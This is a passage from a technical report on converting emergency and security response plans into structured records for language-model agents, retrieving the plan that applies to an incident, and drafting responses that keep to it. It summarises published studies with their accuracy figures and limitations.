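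Format errors were much easier to reduce. Combining several prompting techniques lowered them by 73% on average, and excerpts from the CACAO specification were particularly useful for the two OpenAI models. Asking for the whole playbook in one pass instead of four tripled the errors. When Akbari Gurabi and colleagues returned the error messages to the models for up to five rounds of correction, almost no errors remained in the OpenAI models' playbooks.

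The models still made errors of meaning. They sometimes invented a value for a field that should have stayed empty, and they confused variables for a single step with variables for the whole playbook. The prompting techniques that reduced format errors made the variables less accurate. The OpenAI models also gave different answers about which step came next, even with their randomness set to zero. The correction rounds barely changed the accuracy of the workflow structure, but in the worst cases they lowered the accuracy of the general information by about 20%.

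The task was also easier than converting a typical response plan, because the source playbooks were already structured files and the models never had to find actions in prose. Akbari Gurabi and colleagues left out the commands, the agents that carry them out and the systems they act on, so the converted playbooks were not ready to run.

Newer models still get the format right more reliably than the content. Zych, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *CCR*, used two Claude models to convert technical descriptions of security products into 713 CACAO records, one for each operation that a playbook might call. Every record passed the format check, 32 of them after a correction. Yet on average the records contained only 78.6% of the inputs listed in the source, compared with 99.8% when fixed rules did the conversion without a language model. On about half of the records, the models also added a label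 for the operation's purpose, which the rules could not do. The scoring counted some of the models' improvements on the source as errors, so the true gap is somewhat smaller. For a response plan, it makes sense to have ordinary code copy phone numbers, dates and page references, and to use a model for sentences that need interpretation.

### From prose guidelines to rules

Clinical guidelines are a closer match for most response plans because they are written in prose. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.5 was used to convert British guidelines on diagnosing pancreatic and lung cancer into 96 if-then rules. The model listed the medical terms and then the relations between them before writing the rules. Three clinicians compared each rule with the original statement, using a plain-English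 version of the rule to help them.

Most of the rules were correct, and invented content was rare. The most common error was a missing detail in an otherwise sensible rule, such as the word "urgent" or the disease a patient needed surveillance for. One of the guidelines recommends considering an urgent CT scan for people aged 60 or over who have weight loss and at least one of seven other symptoms. A rule without "urgent" would still select the right patients and scan, so a reviewer could easily approve it without checking the guideline, and the patients might then wait too long.

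Gupta and colleagues also ran the pancreatic cancer rules on 20 invented patients. The recommendations had an F1 score of 82.5%, a measure that falls when recommendations are wrong or missing. Some errors may have arisen when the model extracted facts from the patient descriptions, so the score does not measure the conversion alone.

### Procedures as graphs

Splitting a plan into separate records can lose the order of its actions, even when every action is kept. Garg, Zeng and colleagues (2025) addressed this with SOPStruct, a system described in *Generating Structured Plan Representation of Procedures with LLMs*. GPT-4 first marks where each part of a procedure begins and ends. It then turns each part into subtasks, listing what each one needs, what it produces and which other subtasks must come first. The result is a graph in which an arrow from one subtask to another means the first must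 be done before the second.

Garg and colleagues checked the graphs in two ways. A planner, which is a program that searches for a workable sequence of actions, tested whether someone could get from start to finish with the necessary inputs available at each point. GPT-4 then judged whether the graph included all the relevant information. They compared SOPStruct with a plain list of steps, a plan written like computer code, and a flowchart in BPMN, a standard notation for business processes. These are the completeness scores in per cent:

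| Type of procedure | Plain list | Code style | BPMN flowchart | SOPStruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software instructions | 50.0 | 72.8 | 78.5 | 95.7 |
| Recipes | 59.1 | 89.2 | 78.2 | 92.5 |
| Business processes | 71.7 | 55.7 | 52.3 | 94.0 |

Every SOPStruct graph also passed the planner's test, but that test can miss an omitted subtask because the planner works only from the graph, which can still be connected without it. The completeness scores do use the original text, but the model that wrote the graphs also produced the scores, and it may overlook the same things both times.

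The errors included both omissions and additions. For a corn casserole, the flowchart included mixing the corn but left out the crackers, egg, butter and pepper, and the plain list added an instruction to preheat the oven. In a procedure for reporting accidents, the code-style plan left out the volunteer fire brigade and the volunteer water rescue service. A response plan with that omission would look complete, but nobody would call two of the organisations it depends on.

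SOPStruct preserves the order of steps well but has no separate fields for the responsible party or the deadline, so these details are lost unless the model includes them in a description. Its graphs also cannot contain loops, so they cannot show work that responders repeat until they close an incident. CACAO has a loop step for such work.

### Choosing a format

| Format | What it preserves | Cost to build | Likely errors |
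|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Original wording, including exceptions and explanations | Low, since software does most of the work | Conditions separated from actions, scrambled tables |
| Fielded records | Each action with its condition, responsible party and deadline | Moderate, since someone must check every field | Missing qualifiers, invented values, lost order |
| Flowcharts and graphs | Order, dependencies and branches | Higher, since someone must check the connections too | Missing steps, wrong connections, details dropped from short labels |
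| Executable workflows | Exact conditions that software applies the same way every time | Highest, since the rules need coding, testing and expert review | Wrong conditions applied consistently, omission of anything the format cannot express |

Turning a guideline into executable rules can be worth the effort when the guideline has clear branches. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to help write clinical guidelines as code, then corrected the code using structural checks, test cases and their own review. A small language model extracted the facts about each patient, and the code chose the branch. With Qwen3-8B, this method reached the reference conclusion in 96.3% of cases on one benchmark, compared with 83.2% when the model applied the guideline itself. On another benchmark, the gain was less than one point because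 the rules often left several options open. The comparison covered only small models, and a frontier model may need less help.

Correct rules still give wrong answers when the facts are wrong. The method determined the exact stage in at most 32% of the lung cancer cases tested, even though code did the final calculation.

Some instructions do not fit into an executable format. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) writes security policy as three types of rule: an action is mandatory, one action must come before another, or an action needs approval. These rules do not cover roles, so an instruction that only the incident manager may reconnect a server would have to be simplified or left out, and the finished rule set would not show the omission.

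For most agencies, the best place to start is probably with records that have separate fields and link to the original text. Agencies can then add connections where the order matters and write code for the few conditions that are both important and easy to test, such as a numerical threshold. Converting a whole plan into executable form makes more sense when software will carry out the actions, as in some security work.

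### Why later checks miss conversion errors

Suppose the dengue record lost the word "suspected" during conversion. When a suspected case is reported, the agent applies the record correctly, finds that the trigger condition is not met, and leaves out the investigation. A checking program then compares the draft with the records, finds every action the records require, and reports 100% coverage, even though the guideline required an investigation within 24 hours.

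A better model would not make up for errors in the records, since an agent that follows its records more faithfully also repeats their errors more reliably. A second model that saw only the records would not catch those errors either. When a record contains invented content, such as a deadline the plan never set, the checker will mark a correct draft as wrong for leaving it out.

Someone therefore has to compare the records with the original plan. Checking each record against its source passage reveals missing words and invented values, and checking that every instruction in the plan has a record reveals omitted actions. The owner can also write a few test incidents and work out the required actions from the plan, without looking at the records. A test with one suspected dengue case would expose the missing word.

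An average score is a poor basis for approving records. Zych and colleagues accepted a record if it averaged at least 0.8 over nine checks, so a record could fail one check completely and still pass. In a response plan, the failed check could be the one on the trigger condition. They also labelled each record with the strongest evidence behind it, from "generated" through "reviewed" to "operationally governed", which is more useful for an agency. None of their 713 records had yet reached "reviewed".

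They also store the source file with a hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes if the file does. An agency that did the same could compare hashes whenever it received a new edition of its plan and send the affected records back to the owner before an agent used them again.

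## Finding the plan that applies to the incident

Accurate response plans help only if the agent finds the one that applies to the incident. Whether a plan applies can depend on the cause of the incident, the equipment, the severity or the jurisdiction, and the first report may mention none of these. Even so, most retrieval systems rank plans by how closely their wording resembles the report's.

### Why similar wording misleads

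The ship manuals examined in *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* include two entries for a fault in which vibration readings disappear from the ship's consoles. One covers a loose or damaged signal cable, where the crew restores the connection, and the other covers a faulty sensor, which the crew replaces. Both describe the symptom in identical words, so a search on the symptom cannot distinguish them, and someone has to check the cable to find out which entry applies.

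Severity and jurisdiction cause the same difficulty. A report of dengue matches the dengue record equally well at level B and level C, although different bodies are responsible for each. A national guideline and a city's rule may share most of their sentences.

The right plan may also share very few words with the incident report. In *TSG Suggester*, Pan, Ravva and colleagues (2026) studied troubleshooting guides at Microsoft. Engineers write these guides in terms of repairs, such as restarting a service, while incident reports describe symptoms, such as customers who cannot sign in. In the ship study, a search using the manuals' own terms ranked the correct passage first 34% of the time. With everyday synonyms, that fell to 10%, and the correct passage was among the four retrieved only 19% of the time. People reporting an emergency seldom know the plan's vocabulary, so the lower figures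 are probably more realistic.

### Exact lookup

Exact lookup avoids ranking altogether. EpiPlanAgent, the epidemic planner, works in four steps:

1. Code lists the diseases in the collection.
2. A model reads the report and picks one disease from the list.
3. Code fetches every record filed under that disease.
4. A model breaks the records' trigger conditions into yes-or-no points and checks each against the report.

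Mao and colleagues credit this method with high recall and precision, meaning that it fetches all the relevant records and few others. This holds for the third step if the second step was right. But the model could mistake chikungunya for dengue, since mosquitoes spread both diseases, both cause fever and joint pain, and the collection covers both. The agent would then receive a complete dengue plan, with real deadlines and responsible bodies. Checking the draft against the records would not reveal the mistake, just as it would not reveal a conversion error.

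Measles is not among the eight diseases in the collection, so the list needs a "none of these" option for reports like that. The draft should also state the classification at the top, with the evidence for it and the next most likely choice, so that a reviewer can catch a mistake before reading twenty plausible actions.

Exact lookup is safest when incidents have reliable labels. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing faults in Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many computers. The system finds procedures by keyword because Kubernetes alerts have standardised names. In *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*, Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that uses measurements instead of labels. After fixing a fault, the agent writes a playbook and a small program called a detector. The detector checks the running application for a particular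 condition, such as a missing settings file, and retrieves the matching playbook when it finds that condition. An emergency agency could use similar detectors for triggers that software can measure, such as the height of a river.

### Similarity search

Similarity search needs no classification, so it is easy to set up for a collection that nobody has sorted by incident type. It can rank passages by meaning, using vectors, or by the words they share with the query, usually giving more weight to rare words.

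However, the scores are hard to interpret. Unrelated Kubernetes alerts share so much vocabulary that they look alike, so *ARGUS* discards any past incident with a cosine similarity of 0.55 or less. Another collection would need a different cut-off, which the agency would have to find by testing.

### Structured search

Structured search compares the report with particular parts of a plan. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SOPRAG*, designed a system of this kind for industrial procedures. Before any search, a language model prepares four things from each procedure:

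- a card with the title and a one-line summary
- an entity graph, which links equipment, alarm codes and other named items to the procedure
- a causal graph, which links symptoms and causes to the procedure that resolves them
- a flow graph, which contains the steps and decisions in order

When a query arrives, SOPRAG keeps the procedures whose cards match it best. A model then decides how much weight the equipment, the cause and the steps should have for this query, and the system scores each remaining procedure:

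R = λ · Sim(Q, card) + (1 − λ) · (w_E · E + w_C · C + w_F · F)

Here Q is the query and Sim is similarity in meaning. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the card counts compared with the three graphs. The weights w_E, w_C and w_F add up to 1. The three graph scores work as follows:

- **E, entities.** For each named item in the query, the system combines two values, α · (1 for an exact match, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) · (similarity to the closest stored name). E is the average over all the items, and α sets the importance of exact matches.
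- **C, causes.** The system looks for a stored symptom or cause that resembles the query and leads to the procedure. C is the highest value of the similarity multiplied by a score for the path.
- **F, steps.** F is the similarity between the query and the procedure's best-matching step. The order of the steps does not affect it, although SOPRAG uses the order later, when it drafts the answer.

For a question about monitoring cooling equipment, the model set the weights at 0.7 for entities, 0 for causes and 0.3 for steps. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the right procedure scores 0.6 on its card, 0.9 on entities and 0.5 on steps. Its total is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.69. A procedure for different equipment might have a more similar title and score 0.7 on its card, 0.3 on entities and 0.6 on steps. Its total would be about 0.55, so the right procedure still ranks higher.

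The formula cannot make up for facts missing from the query. If the only reported symptom is that the vibration readings have disappeared, the causal graph links it equally well to the cable and the sensor.

### How well structured search works

Lin and colleagues tested SOPRAG on 800 procedures from four industries. They chose 50 procedures from each industry and had a language model write five questions about each, for a total of 1,000 questions. The table shows how often each method ranked the correct procedure first and how often it ranked that procedure in the top five.

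| Industry (number of procedures) | Keyword search: first / top five | Embeddings: first / top five | SOPRAG: first / top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres (414) | 28% / 55% | 30% / 53% | 40% / 64% |
| Liquid cooling (53) | 45% / 70% | 38% / 75% | 46% / 78% |
| Building management (123) | 58% / 82% | 63% / 86% | 63% / 91% |
| Airline services (210) | 58% / 83% | 67% / 86% | 64% / 93% |

Vector search ("Embeddings" here) ranked the correct airline procedure first more often than SOPRAG did, but only by about eight queries out of 250, which could be chance. SOPRAG included the correct procedure in its top five results more often in every industry.

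The data-centre result is the most relevant to an agency with a large private collection, because those procedures came from real industrial sites, while the airline procedures came from the web. SOPRAG's top five results in the data-centre test omitted the correct procedure for 36% of queries. For those queries, a drafting model given only the top five could not have followed the correct procedure.

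Lin and colleagues also removed parts of the system to measure how much each contributed. On the data-centre queries, first-place accuracy fell from 40% to 28% without the flow graph, which is no better than keyword search. It fell to 31% without the entity graph, to 36% without either the causal graph or the cards, and to 34% when all three graphs had equal weight. On the airline queries, removing the causal graph lowered accuracy the most, from 64% to 55%, while removing the entity graph raised it to 66%. Equal weights gave about the same first-place accuracy as chosen weights but lower top-five accuracy, at 89% compared with 93%. Because the effects differed between the two sets of queries, an agency should test each part on its own plans before paying to build it.

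The steps may contribute so much partly because the questions were written from the procedures themselves, and so may resemble the steps more than a real incident report would. Adding a graph does not always help. In all four industries, three general-purpose graph systems put the correct procedure first less often than keyword search did.

Pan and colleagues tested their system on 314 real incidents and 112 guides. The system follows the headings in each guide, has a model restate each section as the problem it solves, and adds points for service names and error codes that the incident and guide share. It put the right guide first for 54.8% of incidents, compared with 46.2% for ordinary similarity search. Matching names and codes accounted for 6.4 of the 8.6 percentage points gained. The right guide was in the top five for 82.5% of incidents with their system and 81.2% with similarity search.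 The system therefore helps most when the agent will act on the first result, and simple search may be good enough if a person will choose from a list of five.

Extra processing sometimes made the search worse. Grouping passages and summarising the groups, as SafeMate does with long manuals, reduced first-place accuracy to 37.7%. Pan and colleagues think the summaries lost details that distinguish similar guides, such as error codes. Adding written descriptions of screenshots reduced first-place accuracy to 27.6%, since a phrase like "a monitoring dashboard" fits many guides. The scores depend on which guide the engineer used at the time, so a system that found a better one would lose points.

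### Asking for the missing fact

When several plans could apply, the agent can compare their trigger conditions and ask about the fact that distinguishes them. For the missing vibration readings, it should ask whether the signal cable is connected and undamaged. For dengue, it should ask for the response level. A specific question is quicker to answer than a request for more details. If nobody can answer in time, the draft can start with the actions that all the candidate plans share, then list each plan's remaining actions under its trigger condition.

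Some agents can check the fact themselves. *Diviner* (2026) describes a system that finds the causes of faults in large computer infrastructure. Its agent treats past incidents only as hypotheses until it has checked them with live tools. An experiment by Li and colleagues shows why this caution is necessary. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a stream of 200 software incidents. It correctly diagnosed and repaired 62.7% with no memory of earlier incidents, but only 31.8% when it could read summaries of them and choose the relevant ones. The agent tended to keep pursuing the explanation from the first similar case, even when later evidence supported a different one. With playbooks and detectors, it correctly diagnosed and repaired 65.4%.

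### When several plans apply or conflict

An earthquake that starts a fire requires both the earthquake plan and the fire plan. An agent will omit one of them if it takes only the top search result or uses an exact lookup that allows only one incident type. It should instead fetch every plan whose trigger conditions are met, then combine the actions and remove duplicates.

Combining plans is harder when they disagree. For example, a flood that damages a chemical works could trigger both a chemical plan that tells residents to stay indoors and a flood plan that tells them to leave. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, call this kind of conflict local, because it affects only cases that meet both sets of conditions. They also describe intrinsic conflicts, in which two rules give opposite advice for exactly the same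 cases, and implication conflicts, in which a rule for a subgroup contradicts a general one.

Xie and Du looked for such conflicts in 12 Chinese guidelines on a class of diabetes drugs that doctors also use for heart and kidney disease. They found 2,442 local conflicts, 115 implication conflicts and only 37 intrinsic ones. In one local conflict, protecting the kidneys in the long term competes with keeping blood pressure safe now for patients who have both kidney disease and low blood pressure. An agency that checks its plans one at a time will miss nearly all conflicts of this kind.

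Language models were poor at noticing conflicts between rules. When Xie and Du gave models pairs of rules mixed with unrelated ones, the models found only 8% to 18% of the conflicts. GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.298, compared with 0.861 for Xie and Du's method. In their method, a language model turns each recommendation into conditions and an action, and a logic solver then tests whether one case could satisfy both sets of conditions. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they built the test from its output after experts had corrected it. Newer models may also do better. The method translated about one rule in five incorrectly, most often because it dropped a condition stated only in a heading.

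The solver can run this check without an incident, so an agency can settle many conflicts in advance. The version, jurisdiction and authority labels on each record will often show which instruction applies. A current edition replaces an old one, and a binding local rule may override national advice. If two binding instructions still conflict, the agent should present both with their sources and leave the choice to someone with the authority to make it.

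*ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about ME/CFS, a chronic illness on which medical bodies disagree. According to Chen, Britain's NICE rules out cognitive behavioural therapy as a primary treatment, while Germany's IQWiG reports a short-term benefit. A hand-written register lists four such disagreements, with phrases that indicate when a question involves one of them. If the retrieved passages take different sides, the system instructs the model to report both and name their sources.

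On questions about conflicts, ARCagent scored 92.5%, compared with 86.2% without this adjusted retrieval and 87.6% for the underlying model alone. A small language model did the scoring, so the differences are approximate. The method depends on the register being complete. When a question contains none of the listed phrases, the system ranks passages marked as conflicting lower, and a user may never learn that the experts disagree.

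### When no plan fits

If every query in a test has a correct plan, the test doesn't measure whether a system can recognise that none applies. Li and colleagues compared three ways of searching the same playbooks, using 30 incidents whose causes were in the playbooks and 30 whose causes were not.

| Search method | Relevant playbooks found | Retrieved playbooks that were relevant | New incidents for which it returned a playbook anyway | Median time |
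|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 40% | 8% | 100% | 64 seconds |
| A model reading the playbooks | 77% | 53% | 17% | 483 seconds |
| Detectors | 73% | 48% | 30% | 11 seconds |

The embedding search had no cut-off, so it returned playbooks for every new incident. Having a model read the playbooks was the most careful method, but it took eight minutes. In a separate test with the detectors, irrelevant playbooks did little harm because the agent inspected the running application and rejected them. A planning agent that has only a written report cannot inspect the application.

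In the ship study, well-worded questions that named the correct manual produced wrong answers 8% of the time when the collection contained the right procedure. The error rate rose to 60% after the researchers removed both the symptom and the procedure. The model still listed every required step in 28% of cases, sometimes by adapting a similar procedure. The researchers consider this useful in an undocumented emergency, and it may be, but the draft must say that no plan prescribes those steps. The tests used 25 faults and small models, so current frontier models could behave differently.

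*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) measured abstention, which means saying that the available information is insufficient. The study asked 27 models 700 questions that could be answered from a collection of pages about the video game Minecraft, and 300 about items added to the game later. Minecraft is far from emergency planning, but its updates provided a clear way to create questions that the collection couldn't answer.

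The models correctly abstained on 17.1% of the unanswerable questions without retrieval and on 56.4% after one search. With up to two more searches, correct abstentions fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed (68.5% to 69.3%). Repeated searching had looked much better in the disaster-report experiment, but every question there had an answer. Larger and newer models were no better at abstaining.

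Some models denied that the new item existed. When asked about copper horse armour, one replied that the game had no such item, so it would give no protection. Thakur and colleagues count this as an error because something missing from a collection may still exist. A planning agent could make the same mistake with a new disease or chemical. Familiar details also made models more likely to answer. All ten models tested abstained more often when the researchers removed the short scene around each question. This is a concern because incident reports are full of such details.

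An agent that abstains should still give the responder something useful. *PassiveQA* (2026) describes a system that distinguishes between cases where the collection doesn't cover the topic and cases where it does but the user can't supply a necessary fact. A planning agent should do the same, since the agency may need a new plan in the first case and better information in the second. The agent can also name the closest plan and the condition that ruled it out, then offer general instructions from the base plan, such as whom to notify, and clearly label them as general.

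### Testing each case

An agency can test these decisions with incidents for which someone who knows the plans has written down the correct response.

| Case | How to create it | Correct response | Errors to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan fits | Describe an incident in a caller's words, not the plan's | Use that plan | Wrong plan, unnecessary abstention |
| A fact is missing | Remove the detail that separates two plans | Ask for that detail | Guessing, asking about something irrelevant |
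| Several plans apply | Combine two hazards | Use all the plans that apply | Omitting one |
| Plans conflict | Combine conditions that lead to opposite instructions | Apply the rule on authority, or present both | Choosing one without saying so |
| No plan fits | Remove the correct plan from the collection | Abstain and explain why | Using a neighbouring plan, denying the hazard exists |

For the last case, the agency should leave similar plans in the collection. Removing the dengue plan but keeping the chikungunya plan is a harder and more realistic test than asking a disease planner about a gas leak. The agency also has to remove copies, older editions and summaries of the dengue plan, or the agent may find the answer there.

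The agency should report results for each case separately, because a system that always abstains would get every "no plan fits" incident right. Thakur and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in a model trained to abstain, which correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

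## Drafting a response that keeps to the retrieved plan

A model that has the right plan in its prompt can still leave out an action, add one of its own or change the order. Developers can reduce these errors by leaving the model fewer decisions. Methods range from letting the model read the plan and write freely to having software reject any draft that breaks a rule taken from the plan. Stricter methods give firmer guarantees, but they take longer to prepare and work less well for incidents that the plan's writers did not foresee.

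### Plan text in the prompt

The loosest method is to put the plan in the prompt and instruct the model to follow it, much as DisasterResponseGPT did with FEMA's guidance. The prompt then includes the plan's explanations and exceptions as well as its instructions, so the model can adapt sensibly if, for example, the usual shelter is flooded, but nothing forces it to follow the plan. *One Step at a Time* (2026) calls this kind of control advisory, because the model still selects the next step. Control is enforced when separate software sets the order and gives the model one step at a time.

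Giving a model a procedure one step at a time can also cause errors. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (2026) compared putting a whole procedure in Claude Sonnet 4.5's prompt with having software supply the instructions for one step at a time. In the step-by-step version, an extra model call chose the branch at each decision point. This version led to fragmented reasoning and some wrong branches. The added structure guaranteed little because a model still chose the path, and the model could no longer see the whole procedure. For a short plan, it is reasonable to start by putting the full text in the prompt, provided that someone checks the entire draft.

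### A fixed form with a source for every action

A stricter method requires the model to fill in a form. Each entry has an action, a responsible party, a deadline, the identifier of a plan record and a few words quoted from the source passage. Ordinary code then checks that the record exists, belongs to the current edition, and matches the quotation and deadline.

This guarantees that every action cites a real passage, but the passage may not support the action. For example, a model could cite the dengue record for closing a school. The form also doesn't prevent missing actions unless the code starts from the list of retrieved records and requires the model to either turn each one into an action or mark it "not applicable" and give a reason. The form reduces flexibility only modestly. It needs a separate, labelled place for actions outside the plan, because without one a model may attach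 a sensible idea to a loosely related passage.

In *SPIN*, Ozaki and Patel (2026) tested a fixed form without source references on industrial maintenance tasks. The model had to write four matching lists: the tasks, the agent assigned to each, the earlier tasks each depends on, and the expected outputs. A program checked that the lists had equal lengths and consecutive numbers, that each dependency referred to an earlier task, and that every assigned agent was on an approved list. If a plan failed, the errors went back to the model for repair.

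The results varied widely among the five models, which each wrote 141 plans. The share of valid plans rose from 69.5% to 100% for Llama 4 Maverick, but only from 2.1% to 17.0% for a GPT-OSS model, and it barely changed for two others. An agency therefore needs a fallback for drafts that never pass, such as showing the responder the retrieved plan. A draft that passes can also be wrong, because a plan that assigned an evacuation to the catering department would be valid as long as that department was on the list.

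A planning agent should not copy SPIN's second feature, which stops execution as soon as a model judges that the tasks so far are enough to answer the user's request. Over 261 scenarios, this cut the number of executed tasks from 1,061 to 623, while the share of tasks accomplished rose from 63.8% to 70.6%. Stopping early is useful when someone wants an answer about a pump, but a response plan may require a notification or a report after the immediate problem appears to be over.

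### Procedures that run as workflows

In a workflow, the model works through a procedure instead of writing a complete plan at the start. Kulkarni (2025), in *Agent-S*, automated three procedures for helping sellers on an online marketplace. The procedures are plain text, with indentation to show the branches. When a seller asks why a product listing is blocked, for example, the agent checks the seller's account, asks for the listing's ID, looks up its status and follows the branch for that status. It repeats this cycle:

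1. A model reads the procedure and a log of previous steps and their results, then names the next action.
2. Search software matches that name to the closest entry in a fixed list of actions.
3. A second model prepares whatever the action needs, such as a question for the seller or the values for a database lookup.
4. The system carries out the action, and a third model checks any reply from the seller.
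5. The result goes into the log, along with whether the step succeeded.

This design handles common problems well. In Kulkarni's examples, the agent retried a failed lookup, but asked the seller for a new ID when the old one was invalid. If the seller asked where to find the ID, the agent searched the help documents, answered and returned to the procedure. It gives up after repeating the same action more than twice.

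The fixed list stops the agent from carrying out an unapproved action, but a model still picks the next step, so the agent can choose an approved action at the wrong time. Kulkarni also describes no minimum similarity for the matching, so it would replace an invented action with the listed action whose name is closest, which can hide the mistake.

In 220 artificial sessions with 1,221 steps, GPT-4o mini chose the correct next step 97.8% of the time, compared with 56.5% for GPT-3.5. If errors were independent, GPT-4o mini would complete a ten-step procedure without a mistake about 80% of the time. The true figure could be higher because the errors were clustered. When the agent carried on after a failed step, Kulkarni counted every later step as wrong. Both models are old, and newer ones should do better but could still make mistakes.

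Using code instead of a model to select the next step guarantees the order of the steps. Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint First, Model Second*, turn an expert's procedure into a program that calls a model for limited tasks but never lets it choose the path. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) separates three kinds of step. In the first, a reviewed function runs without a model. In the second, a model answers a bounded question, and software uses the answer to select the next step. In the third, a model writes free text, which can never determine the next step. *Workflow as Knowledge* (2026) includes an approval step, at which a person can accept, reject or defer an action before it takes effect.

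For a dengue report, the model might only have to classify the case as confirmed, clinically diagnosed, suspected or unclear. Code would then add the investigation, the bodies responsible at that response level and the 24-hour limit. The model could not change the deadline because it would never write it. It could still misclassify the case, which would produce a well-formed draft based on the wrong branch of the plan.

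The main drawback of fixed workflows is maintenance. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which concerns software development, describes them as laborious to write, tied to a single task and liable to break when a rule changes or a team reorganises. A workflow also can't handle situations its author left out. *AgentOrch* (2026) contrasts a workflow that a model writes before seeing any particular case with an agent that chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. Only the agent can respond to an unexpected event that nobody wrote a branch for.

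Fixed workflows save time during an incident. *Beyond State Machines* (2026) estimates that an agent needs about k + 2 model calls to retrieve a procedure with k steps, work through it and summarise the result. Packaging the procedure as one tool replaces its separate tool calls with a single call.

### A plan library combined with temporal logic

The strictest method states rules that the draft must satisfy and has software search for a plan that satisfies them. Temporal logic is a notation for rules about order. Its main symbols are □ for "always", ◇ for "eventually" and U for "until". A typical rule looks like this:

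□(event → ◇ response)

It means that whenever the event happens, the response must follow at some point. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, used such rules to direct a swarm of robots in a simulated emergency at a chemical plant. Their system has four stages:

1. Experts read the emergency plans and write the rules as a formula. They also set priorities, such as rescuing people before fighting fires.
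2. Software converts the formula into an automaton, a diagram of the permitted sequences. It then searches for a way to divide the tasks among groups of robots that follows a permitted sequence and finishes quickly.
3. For each task, a similarity search retrieves the closest plan from a library. A language model analyses that plan, outlines the steps and their dependencies, and writes them in a fixed format. If the steps need something that the robots have not found, such as water, the system adds a search for it.
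4. An operator can correct the steps, and an optimisation program assigns them to individual robots.

The system completed 96% of its tasks, compared with 76% for the best other method tested. It finished 72.6 tasks on average, while the next-best method finished 31.3. In a physical trial on a 16-by-14-metre model of a plant, eight robots and three operators completed all eight tasks.

Removing the retrieved plans lowered the planning quality score from 9.8 to 5.4 and the number of finished tasks from 97.6 to 47.3. Removing the operator's checks lowered them almost as much, to 5.9 and 57.4. The main comparison of components has no version without temporal logic, so it does not show how much the rules contributed.

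People also did more work than "sparse" involvement suggests. In one 11-minute simulation, the operator made 140 inputs, or about one every five seconds. Measured stress fell by 11.2%. The 49% fall that the abstract reports as physiological stress comes from a workload questionnaire.

Chen and colleagues report 100% accuracy in the ordering of tasks. That accuracy is relative to the formula, which differs from the plans in several places. For a leak of hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas, the plan tells responders to inspect the area, ignite the gas if feasible, then apply activated carbon to adsorb it, and keep monitoring. The formula has this rule, in which ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

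leak → (inspect ∧ ◇(ignite ∨ adsorb) ∧ ◇monitor)

Robots that ignited the gas and never applied the carbon would satisfy the formula. For a poisoned person, the plan calls for oxygen before the rescue, but the formula has no symbol for oxygen. In an electrical fire, the plan allows foam as an alternative to cutting the power, while the formula always requires cutting it. The language model also receives the plan text and may well include the steps missing from the formula, but the logic would not detect it if the model left them out.

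"Eventually" also sets no deadline, so a rescue the next day would satisfy the rule. An agency could write better formulas or use a form of temporal logic that includes clock times, but someone would still have to check every rule against the plan, as with plan records.

### Fine-tuning, retrieval and lookahead

Two related systems for responding to cyberattacks constrain the draft differently, by predicting what each action would achieve. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, started with DeepSeek-R1-14B, a model small enough to run on an organisation's own hardware. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 68,000 examples of incident information paired with correct answers and reasoning. When an incident occurs, the system picks out details such as vulnerability identifiers from computer logs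 and retrieves current threat intelligence about them rather than playbooks.

The system tracks progress with six yes-or-no values: whether responders have contained the attack, assessed it, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, strengthened the system and restored services. All six start at "no". The planning algorithm then works as follows:

1. The model proposes three possible next actions.
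2. For each one, the model simulates the rest of the recovery three times, predicting the new values and choosing further actions until all six are "yes".
3. The system averages the number of actions in each set of simulations and selects the candidate with the shortest predicted recovery.
4. The model predicts the new values after that action, and the cycle repeats until the plan is complete.

Hammar and colleagues call an action hallucinated if it does not change the expected recovery time. This is very different from testing whether the action follows the retrieved plan. CISA's playbook requires agencies to report certain incidents, but a report normally changes none of the six values, so it would count as a hallucination even when the playbook requires it. The definition would also accept a useful action that appears in no playbook.

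They prove that the selected action is not hallucinated if at least one candidate is sound and the following condition holds:

δ > 2η · J · (J′ + 1)

Here δ is the smallest reduction in expected recovery time that any sound action produces, and η is a limit on how far the model's predictions differ from what would really happen. J is the longest true expected recovery time from any stage, and J′ is the longest the model predicts. The proof also assumes finite recovery times and enough simulations to give accurate averages.

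If J and J′ are both ten actions and every sound action saves at least one, this condition requires η to be below 1/220, or about 0.0045. The model's probabilities for the possible outcomes would have to be almost exactly right.

A second result covers the chance that all the candidates are hallucinated. If h is the model's true hallucination rate and h̄ is the rate in a sample of L actions, then for any margin ε:

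P(h ≥ h̄ + ε) ≤ e^(−2ε²L)

Suppose three of 30 sampled actions were hallucinated. With 99% confidence, the true rate would be below about 38%. The chance that three candidates were all hallucinated would then be at most about 5%, and more candidates would lower it further. This calculation treats the candidates as independent, but a model that has misread an incident may make the same mistake in all three. In the experiments, the hallucination rate fell more slowly than the theory predicts as the number of candidates grew. Hammar and colleagues conclude that the theory's conditions were not fully met, and they recommend human validation in most cases.

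### Abstaining when predictions disagree

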